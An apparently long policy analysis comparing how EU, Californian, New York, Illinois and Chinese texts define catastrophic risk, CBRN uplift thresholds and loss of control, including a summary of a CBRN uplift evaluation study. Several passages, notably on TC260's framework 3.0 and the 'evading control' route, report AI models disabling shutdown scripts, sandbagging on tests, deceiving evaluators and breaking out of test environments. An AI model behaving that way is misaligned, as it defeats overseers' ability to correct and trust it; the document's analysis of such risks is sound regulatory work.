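The list was a compromise. According to Hacker and colleagues, negotiators argued over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. The four named risks mostly reflect the first view. Companies must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will have much effect.

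Signatories then have to define "systemic risk tiers" for each named risk. The tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one. The Code also requires a safety margin, and signatories must reduce any risk they find unacceptable before going ahead. But each company decides where the tiers begin and which risks are acceptable. The Code lists 14 kinds of capability that could be sources of risk, including self-replication and the automation of AI research, but sets no threshold for any of them.

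### One threshold, three companies

Help with biological or chemical weapons is the best candidate for a shared threshold, because the large developers have roughly the same concern, that a model could let someone without expertise make a weapon. They usually describe the danger in terms of uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold, which covers all CBRN weapons. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for biological and chemical risks. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a CBRN threshold much like Amazon's. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below applies only to the 2025 wording.

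| | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A "non-subject matter expert" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree |
| Compared with what | Other publicly available research or tools | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the definition |
| How much help | "Material uplift" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly help" |
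| To do what | "Reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Create a known threat | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
| Which weapons | CBRN | Biological and chemical | CBRN |

A model could cross some of the three thresholds and not others. If it gave novices much better help with a known pathogen than they could have found in 2021, but no better than they can now get from other public sources, it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could cross Amazon's and Anthropic's thresholds but not the OpenAI threshold in the table. A model that helped people make a weapon but not release it would meet OpenAI's wording but not that of the other two companies.

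Amazon's baseline of publicly available tools changes over time, like the EU's "most advanced" standard. Each time someone releases a better free tool, a new model adds less to what is already available, so a company can stay below the threshold because its competitors were careless about what they released. OpenAI avoided this by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

A sufficiently dangerous model would cross all three thresholds. If a student with one biology course could use it to make and release a known pathogen, and could not have come close without it, no company could plausibly argue that the model was below its threshold. Intermediate cases are harder to decide because they depend on what "material", "meaningful" and "significantly" mean. Policymakers who tried to define power-seeking had the same problem with "substantially".

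Companies also differ in how close a model may come to a threshold before they react. Google sets alert thresholds well below what it calls critical capability levels, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that family of models. It does this so that a model that triggers no alert is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels.

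### Whether tests can settle the question

Evaluators can put a number on "material". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turned the companies' language into separate tests and applied them to a frontier model before its release. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, and the tests closely follow the wording of Amazon's threshold.

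The researchers recruited over 500 people with a little relevant education. Participants in the biology group had completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but people who had finished a biology degree could not take part. Anthropic's example of a "basic" background is an undergraduate science degree, so the two companies are describing different people. The researchers gave everyone a fictional attacker, a weapon and a target, and asked for a written plan. In most scenarios the attacker worked alone with $7,500.

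One group could use the model from the start, and another had only an internet search engine. A third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security operations then scored each plan without knowing whether the planners had used the model. The researchers brought in more experts when the scores were far apart.

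The uplift counted as material only if plans made with the model scored better on at least one measure. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale (one point on a 0–10 scale). It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

| Type of weapon | Rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
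|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The second column gives the share of model-assisted work that experts rated as at least as good as an expert's instruction. The third gives the lowest of the experts' average estimates.

The model passed the test for expert-level instruction in all four areas but gave material uplift in only one, radiological weapons. A rule about "expert-level" help would therefore have covered this model for all four types of weapon, while a rule about uplift would have covered it only for radiological weapons. The passes also depended on the pass mark, which Gupta and colleagues set at 10% after discussions with their experts. At 20%, the model would have failed in biology, and at 30% it would have failed in nuclear weapons too.

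Other, less visible choices also affected the result. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they had already written. This improvement came close to the threshold but did not count, partly because the rule also required improvement in plans written from scratch. The comparison group had a search engine but no chatbot. If it had also used other companies' free AI models, which "publicly available tools" may include, the uplift would probably have been smaller.

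One of the tests shows how a precise measure can fail to measure danger. To check whether the model gave technical instruction, the researchers searched its conversations for a reply containing a word from one list, which included "procedure" and "steps", and a word from another, which included "gram" and "liter". Between 96% and 98% of the conversations passed, but a cake recipe would pass too.

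Despite these problems, the researchers set out their criteria clearly enough for others to dispute them, which few companies do. They cite work by McCaslin and colleagues, who found in 2025 that no company's model report met a common set of standards for reporting chemical and biological tests. An earlier RAND experiment, using models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without AI, but with only 15 teams it could easily have missed a real effect.

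Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened, and adding participants would not change that. The result also depends on when the test takes place. The model crossed the radiological threshold in one test, but no longer did when its developers retested it after training it on examples aimed at the problem and updating its content filters. A regulator would have to decide which test counts.

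Tests are also better at finding a capability than at ruling one out. If a model doesn't give useful help with a weapon, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have been sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. The EU's Code requires companies to guard against both problems and make their tests reproducible. They must normally also use outside evaluators, but may go without if they search early and find nobody qualified. The European Commission's *Recital 111* to the Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Testers might therefore discover only after release that a model can help make a weapon.

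### Does delegation show that the law cannot define capabilities?

Lawmakers in Brussels and three American states wanted to regulate dangerous capabilities and had expert advice, but none of them set a level. The European Commission had already given up on listing what a general-purpose model must be able to do. The companies left to set the levels used the words "material" and "meaningful". A sceptic might conclude that a treaty conference has little chance of doing what these legislatures did not.

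The usual reply is that law often sets a duty and leaves the measurement to standards. A building law can require a staircase to be safe without stating how much weight each step must hold, because engineers maintain a standard for that and can update it without new legislation. EU product law works the same way. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, explains that a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. SB 53 also points towards standards by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international ones into their frameworks.

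The reply refutes the strong version of the sceptic's argument. Delegation is an ordinary way to write law, and California's abandoned definition suggests that politics was as much a reason for delegating as the difficulty of writing a definition. But the comparison with staircases makes the AI laws look better than they are. Frontier developers currently write their own thresholds, while builders don't write the standard for their staircases. The same model can also pass one company's threshold and fail another's, whereas two engineers who load the same step will get nearly the same answer. Dean Ball's point about aviation regulators applies here too.

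That could change, because Gupta and colleagues fixed their groups, comparisons and pass marks before deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. Another laboratory could therefore, in principle, repeat the test and check the result. They expect the scoring and thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve, so whoever takes over the standard from the companies will have to keep revising it.

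## What counts as a catastrophic risk in the American state laws

Legislators in the three states let developers define dangerous capabilities, but they defined the harm themselves. In California, New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

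1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The California Legislature wrote this definition first. It excluded risks from already public information, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section excludes losses in share value. The legislators defined some of the terms but left most of the difficult ones undefined.

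| Words in the definition | Where a reader can find their meaning |
|---|---|
| "Frontier model", "frontier developer", "deploy", "property" | In the acts |
| Murder, assault, extortion, theft | In each state's criminal law |
| "Foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "cyberattack", "meaningful", "evading the control" | Nowhere in the acts |

California's act defines catastrophic risk twice. The second definition, in the provisions that protect employees who report dangers, applies to any foundation model that a frontier developer works on, so an employee can report a catastrophic risk from a model too small to be a frontier model.

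### "Material" risks and "material" contributions

The definition describes a risk, so developers have to apply it before anything has gone wrong. American courts have long interpreted "foreseeable", which in negligence cases roughly means what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. "Material" is harder, because the legislators gave no probability and there are two sensible ways to read the word. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of helping to kill 51 people, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping to kill a million. Someone who takes "material" to mean reasonably likely would worry only about the first model. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of deaths would worry more about the second, because the result is about 5 for the first and 100 for the second.

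The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage is presumably included because thieves could copy a badly guarded model. Deployment means making the model available to other people, so the developer may be several steps removed from the harm, and how large its part must be depends on the meaning of "materially contribute." If a trained chemist spends two years making a nerve agent and a chatbot saves him two weeks, lawyers will disagree about whether that contribution is material, because the chatbot solved a real problem but he would have finished anyway.

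The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which used the term "critical harm", covered this in more detail. It set three conditions for attributing harm to a developer when another person inflicted it. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in bringing the harm about. The other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The developer also had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. The example of the chemist's fortnight would probably fail the first condition.

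New York dropped this clause when it adopted California's wording. The replacement text keeps only a developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible (New York State Senate, 2026).

### Fifty people, a billion dollars, one incident

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together toward the threshold of more than 50, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Johnson's CalMatters article, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, both misstate the threshold as "50 or more", an error that would matter only in an incident with exactly 50 victims. *California's SB 53* makes a larger error by listing expert help with weapons as a separate item beside the thresholds. A reader would conclude that such help is a catastrophic risk however few people it endangers.

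The weakest part of the casualty threshold is the term "serious injury", which California's act doesn't define. If an attacker released chlorine in a station, and 200 people spent a night in hospital with breathing trouble and then recovered, doctors could describe every injury accurately and still not know whether the law treats them as serious. Elsewhere, the act uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", also without defining them. Because the threshold leaves out "physical", a lawyer could argue that serious psychiatric harm counts.

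Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen bank balances should count, and stolen trade secrets probably do too. Lost business is less certain to count, because a cyberattack that closes a port for two weeks could cost shippers $1.5 billion in missed sales without damaging anything they own. An earlier draft of the California bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which may have been broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used both phrases interchangeably in its September 2025 analysis.

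The billion-dollar threshold will also fall in real terms, because the current definition does not adjust it for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

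None of the three legislatures explained what counts as a single incident. A pandemic that starts with one release probably qualifies, even if people die over two years in ninety countries, because all the deaths arise from that release. But if an AI agent tricked six million people out of $200 each, the $1.2 billion loss could count as one incident or as six million.

### What the model has to do

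The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the choice of the three routes more fully than the choice of numbers. An expert panel that Newsom convened had recommended looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what older technology, such as search engines, already made possible. In the committee's view, each route involves something that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a frontier model can compile information about deadly pathogens and guide someone through making one, while a search engine can lead them to the information.

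"Expert-level" does not specify what kind of expert. A doctoral student in microbiology and a retired weapons engineer are both experts, but they would give very different help. The phrase also describes the quality of the help, not how much difference it makes. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave expert-level instruction on all four types of weapon but material uplift on only one. The state laws therefore rely on "materially contribute" to exclude cases in which good advice made little difference, and they define neither phrase.

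A cyberattack or listed crime counts only if the model acts without any meaningful human involvement, but the legislators did not specify whose involvement matters. A criminal who watches his AI agent work, and could stop it, is supervising it in the ordinary sense, even though his supervision does not protect his victims. The word "meaningful" is also hard to apply. Someone who approves 400 of an agent's actions at a rate of one a second is involved, but hardly anyone would call that oversight.

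"Cyberattack" could mean anything from guessing a password to disabling a power grid. The high thresholds exclude the minor cases, but the term could still be hard to apply when an agent does damage by mistake. An agent that deletes a hospital network's records while tidying up its storage has done what an attacker might do, but "attack" is an odd word for an accident.

The list of crimes is short and omits arson and manslaughter. Crimes also usually depend on what the offender was thinking. Suppose an AI agent cuts the power to several intensive care units to reduce an electricity bill. A human who did this would be a murderer if they meant to kill the patients, but not if they had no idea what the circuits supplied. The current laws cover conduct that would be a listed crime if a human had committed it, but they do not specify what that human knew or intended. SB 1047, the vetoed bill,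 dealt with this by specifying a human "with the requisite mental state".

Evading control may be the broadest route because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. A model that copies itself to an outside server against instructions has clearly evaded control. A model that ignores a request to stop and finishes its task thirty seconds later is harder to classify. So is a model that a user has persuaded to ignore its safety rules, since it is outside the developer's control but still under the user's.

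*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary for readers interested in AI safety, describes this route as "loss of control". The California Legislature also used that phrase in its definition of critical safety incidents. Neither text explains the phrase, and the two uses may not mean the same thing. A company could lose control of a model without the model evading anyone, for example if an engineer lost the passwords.

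A plain malfunction might not fit any of the three routes. If a model that runs a chemical plant misreads a sensor and 60 workers die, the incident involves no weapon, probably no listed crime and arguably no evasion. The California Legislature's findings list both "malfunctions" and malicious use as sources of catastrophic risk, but the definition covers a malfunction only if it fits one of the routes.

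### What the exclusions remove

The exclusion for public information replaced an earlier test in SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee limited the exclusion to harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible, but admitted that this was imperfect, since another advanced AI might have produced that information.

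SB 53's drafters closed that gap by requiring the information to be available "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The fix depends on people being able to tell whether a chatbot wrote a web page, and often they cannot. The phrase "substantially similar form" is also open to argument. A model might combine steps from forty published papers into a single protocol that is not itself public. The committee's comparison with search engines suggests that it would not have wanted to exclude such a protocol.

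The exclusion for lawful government activity applies only to the federal government. If the US Air Force lawfully uses a frontier model to plan a strike, the risk is outside the definition, but the exclusion does not cover state police or foreign armies. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the bill's last amendments added both this exclusion and the one for public information. The remaining exclusion, for combinations of software, seems redundant, because the main definition already leaves out risks where the model does not materially contribute to the harm.

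### Five cases

The following cases all assume that the developer could foresee a material risk of the event.

The definition covers a chemical attack that kills 60 people if a frontier model gave the attacker expert-level help. It is hard to see how anyone who accepted those facts could disagree, so in a real dispute the developer would contest the facts. It might argue that the model's advice was no better than a good student's, or that the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library.

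Suppose one unsupervised agent attacks twenty hospitals and 51 patients die. There are just enough deaths to meet the threshold, and disabling a hospital's computers is a cyberattack on any reading. Whether the definition is met depends on whether the attacks are a "single incident". If the agent exploits a flaw in software that all twenty hospitals use, and does it within an hour, most people would see one incident. If it attacks one hospital a week for twenty weeks, most would see twenty incidents, each with two or three deaths.

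The drafting history supports a narrow reading, because legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered a campaign. But the California Legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and preventing this sort of attack is surely one of them. New York's act has no such instruction, so courts in the two states could reach different conclusions from the same words.

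The definition does not cover a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of data and equipment if a gang directs the model throughout. Humans are meaningfully involved, there is no weapon of a listed kind, and the model does what its users want. The attack would still not be covered if it killed 10,000 people. Nor would it be covered because the gang got round the developer's safeguards and so put the model outside the developer's control, since the gang, rather than the model, did the evading.

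Dougherty (2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) cites helping users commit cyberattacks as an example of the harms that the Illinois act addresses.

All three states expressly exclude losses in a company's share value, so an autonomous cyberattack that wiped $1.2 billion off a company's share value and did little other damage would not count. Without the exclusion, shares would probably count as intangible property, and $1.2 billion is only 0.12% of the value of a trillion-dollar company, whose share price can move by more than that on an ordinary morning. If the agent stole $1.2 billion from customers' accounts, the stolen money would count, whatever happened to the share price.

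If a government used frontier models to manipulate millions of voters and changed the result of an election, this would fall outside the definition on any reading, because nobody dies or loses property and deceiving voters is not a listed crime. The omission was not an oversight, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed propaganda and election deepfakes at some length in the same analysis as the definition. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

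Only the hospital case depends on an undefined word, which is a better result than the sceptics might expect. But the stated facts of the chemical attack include the words "expert-level", which settles that case's hardest question in advance. The definition clearly does not apply in the other three cases, although most people would call two of those events catastrophic.

### How the drafts changed

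State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 originally listed "hazardous capabilities", which the committee renamed "critical harm" in June 2024. The harms included mass casualties from a weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The harm from cyberattacks could span "multiple related incidents", and the list also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly approved the bill by 41 votes to 9 that August, with the $500 million figure still in it. Newsom then vetoed it, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them.

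By July 2025, SB 53 defined catastrophic risk using different thresholds of more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. According to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and had to involve a "dangerous capability", a separately defined term. Dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and the ability to commit certain crimes, including any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention".

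When legislators merged the two definitions that September, they dropped assistance with cyberattacks and replaced "limited" human intervention with "no meaningful" human involvement. They also narrowed the crimes covered from serious and violent felonies to murder and assault, and removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". In explaining the new text, the committee still mentioned a model's ability to write malicious code, although the definition no longer covered writing it for a human attacker.

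The casualty threshold, by contrast, fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. Under the new definition, a single attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophic harm, but a campaign of small attacks that killed 150 in total might no longer count.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed its own bill in June 2025, which defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill did not list evading control as a separate way for harm to qualify, or require the harm to come from a single incident.

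The five cases come out differently under each text:

| Case | SB 1047, June 2024 | RAISE Act, first version | SB 53, July 2025 | Current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 60 deaths | Depends on "mass casualties" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Twenty hospital attacks, 51 deaths | Depends on "mass casualties" | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on "single incident" |
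| $2 billion cyberattack under human direction | Covered if it hits critical infrastructure | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $1.2 billion fall in share value | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| Election manipulation | Depends on the catch-all | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

No two of these texts give the same five answers, although legislators in just two states wrote all of them within about fifteen months. The drafters became more precise by replacing "mass casualties" with a number, removing the catch-all and settling the question about shares. But they also changed their minds about which disasters to include, a choice that better drafting cannot resolve.

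### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

Nobody seems to have given a reason for the numbers. The findings at the start of the California and New York acts do not mention 50, 100 or $1 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the figures when it explained the definition but did not justify them. The committee also listed the ways SB 53 had become narrower but did not include the change from 100 to 50, presumably because that change made the bill broader.

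Legislators probably did not set these thresholds by weighing lives against property. The July version of SB 53 equated harm to about 100 people with $1 billion in damage, or $10 million a person. The September version halved the casualty threshold but kept the $1 billion, which implies $20 million a person. If legislators had been working from a fixed value per person, they would have halved both. They may have lowered the casualty threshold in exchange for the narrower wording elsewhere, though there is no direct evidence of this.

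An arbitrary number can still be a good legal threshold. Drivers can obey a speed limit of 30 even though no one can prove that it should be 30 and not 32. Legislators can settle such a question with a vote, but treaty negotiators defending a threshold of 50 against a government that preferred 5,000 would find no argument for it in the Californian record.

### Three states with the same text

The definition's spread from California to New York and Illinois seems to support the view that a treaty could define catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two and describes the three laws as an effective national standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, matches California's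 definition word for word, apart from numbering and the way it writes figures. So does New York's replacement text. Both even include California's exclusion that seems to have no effect.

New York's legislators had already passed their own definition, and they replaced it with California's. Evidently one legislature can adopt another's wording, and officials in three states were willing to work with California's. The states also had a practical reason to copy it, since a developer that operates nationwide would rather deal with one definition than three. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the states harmonised the main duties on purpose.

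But states that want uniformity have a reason to copy any definition that another state already uses, good or bad. A better test would be whether drafters working separately arrive at the same definition. The closest case was in the summer of 2025, when California and New York each had their own version. The two versions had the same $1 billion threshold and almost the same 100-person threshold. They differed on whether helping someone with a cyberattack should count, whether evading control was a danger in its own right, and how to treat harm that another person inflicted. The drafts were not fully independent, because both resemble SB 1047.

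The three states also share a language, a common-law tradition and a federal government whose lawful activities they all exempt. EU lawmakers, who share none of these, defined systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

Identical wording does not guarantee identical results, even within the United States. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency will all be receiving reports under the same definition. New York's office can write rules to implement its state's act, so it could define "serious injury" for New York, but the other two states would not have to follow it.

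## China's rules: risk lists, grading and standards

Chinese regulators have published long lists of AI risks, including terrorists building weapons and AI systems escaping human control. But none of China's binding AI rules appears to define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest wording is in non-binding guidance and unfinished technical standards.

| Text | Legal force | Frontier AI | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control |
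|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force 2026) | Statute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding rule | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Measures on labelling AI content (2025) | Binding rule | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Implementation opinions on AI agents (2026) | Policy document | Defines "agent" | Mentions "systemic risks" | Listed |
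| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Defines "agent" | Lists misuse of weapons knowledge | Described as a scenario |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Mentions advanced models | Mentioned | Listed, with examples |
| Draft guide to safe AI applications (2026) | Guidance | Defines "large model" | Grades risk in five levels | Mentioned |

### What the binding rules cover

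Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, points out that the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion. The article creates no new duties for developers and does not address any specific danger, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks, so it contains nothing a treaty drafter could copy.

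Article 17 of the interim measures on generative AI requires a company to register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the company must show under Article 4 that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

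Whether a service must register therefore depends on its influence, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A chatbot built on a small model has to register if it can sway public opinion, while a laboratory that trains a far more capable model but never offers it to the public probably does not. Legal scholars and industry figures wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open release of models, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. California's law, by contrast, applies once a developer starts a large enough training run.

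The labelling measures are also binding, and a mandatory national standard specifies how companies should mark AI-generated content. These labels identify content as AI-generated but do not indicate what else the system that made it can do.

The newest of these texts is about AI agents, and English-language reports make it sound stricter than it is. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that three government bodies issued it in May, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its Chinese title includes the term "implementation opinions", which usually means a document that sets policy for officials to carry out. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says it requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from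 improper behaviour by agents. In the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the corresponding sentence does not specify who has to comply, and it appears under a heading about improving toolchains, in a part about developing the technology.

The opinions also call for a governance system with "clear bottom lines and red lines", but the passage does not specify them. Elsewhere, The Straits Times reported, the three bodies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

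The Chinese government defined an "agent" as an intelligent system with autonomous capabilities for "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". China's main AI standards committee had already defined it as a system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal on its own, and that *generally* has memory. A program that meets every other condition but keeps no memory between steps would be an agent under the committee's definition and arguably not under the government's. The difference probably has no practical effect yet, since neither definition triggers a penalty.

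### What the AI Safety Governance Framework lists

That committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. It works under the CAC's guidance and has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) compares it to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), however, attributed version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which could lead readers to think it is a regulation.

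Version 2.0 sorts nearly thirty risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model that makes things up.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI, whether they misuse it or have an accident.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, strained electricity supplies and, at the extreme, AI that escapes human control.

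The classes group risks by source rather than severity, so a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence is in the same class as one that threatens humanity.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons at some length. According to the explanation quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of these weapons, and some systems can also look up more. It adds that extremists could use these systems to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data.

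The same fear led California's legislators to write "expert-level assistance" into their definition, but TC260 did not specify how much assistance would count. TC260 also lists missiles, which California's definition does not, and the wording that Jiang and others quote omits radiological weapons, which California includes.

The first version of the framework described AI escaping human control. TC260 made the scenario more specific in version 2.0, where AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Officials would struggle to use this as a legal test, because nobody agrees on how to tell whether a machine is self-aware, and finding that an AI had broken the rules would be of little use once it was competing with humanity for control.

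TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more practical. Its inherent risks include models that deviate from expected behaviour to finish a task. They may obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get round security measures, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

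The Chinese guidance is more specific about evading control than the American statutes are. Engineers can check a log to see whether a model disabled a shutdown script, but they would have more trouble determining whether it evaded control, which California's statute does not define. However, TC260 attached no threshold or penalty to any of these behaviours.

TC260 also uses "loss of control" for several different things. In version 2.0, the phrase refers to people losing control of weapons knowledge, which then gets into the wrong hands. In version 3.0, the same Chinese word describes both AI agents that misbehave and a single robot that malfunctions in an automated warehouse. If negotiators agreed to prohibit "loss of control" and one side relied on TC260's usage, the prohibition might also cover ordinary equipment malfunctions.

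Zhang and colleagues write that the dangers named in California's law "directly parallel" those in TC260's framework. The headings match, but they cover different things. California's definition leaves out cyberattacks directed by a human. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists these attacks first among its cybersecurity risks, because AI lets attackers carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. It lists autonomous attacks separately, including those an agent starts while pursuing a legitimate task.

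Another entry would be hard for the US government to accept. Under supply-chain security, TC260 lists the danger that "certain countries" will use technology monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It does not name the United States, but the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the list counts a US AI safety policy as an AI safety risk.

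In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls for active research into consensus norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks", but it does not define the term there. The wording suggests that the committee thinks agreement on the subject has yet to be reached.

### Grading the use instead of the model

TC260 added a five-level grading system in version 2.0. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is.

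TC260 explained how this would work in a draft guide to safe AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). An organisation first identifies the risks of a planned application and gives it one of the five grades. It then assesses how mature the safety practices are at each company involved. Each company's maturity level should be at least as high as the application's grade, so a company that falls short has to improve or be replaced.

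If a hospital used one model to schedule cleaners and to set drug doses, the scheduling might be low risk and the dosing major risk, the fourth level. The company that built the dosing system and the hospital that runs it would both need to reach at least the fourth level of maturity. They should also plan for someone to take over with one click, return to an earlier version or shut the system down in an emergency. In California, the hospital's use of the model would not affect whether it counted as a frontier model.

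The Chinese grade changes when the use changes, unlike a model's status in the EU, which can change when a competitor releases a better model. The guide recommends testing every year, and rechecking the whole safety design if the setting, level of intelligence or scale of use changes markedly.

Grading by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use is less suited to dangers that exist before anyone has built an application. If a newly trained model can design a pathogen but is stored on a server with no users, there is no setting to assess and the scale of use is zero. Only the level of intelligence would reflect the danger. California's definition covers this case, at least in principle, because it includes risks from developing and storing a model.

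The levels also have no published grading method. The guide refers readers to "relevant national standards" for one but doesn't give their numbers, though it does for most of the other standards it cites. According to Sheehan and Singer, ten days after TC260 released version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a grading standard. They describe the system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt it. A health regulator and a transport regulator could therefore interpret "extremely serious" differently.

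### A large model is not a frontier model

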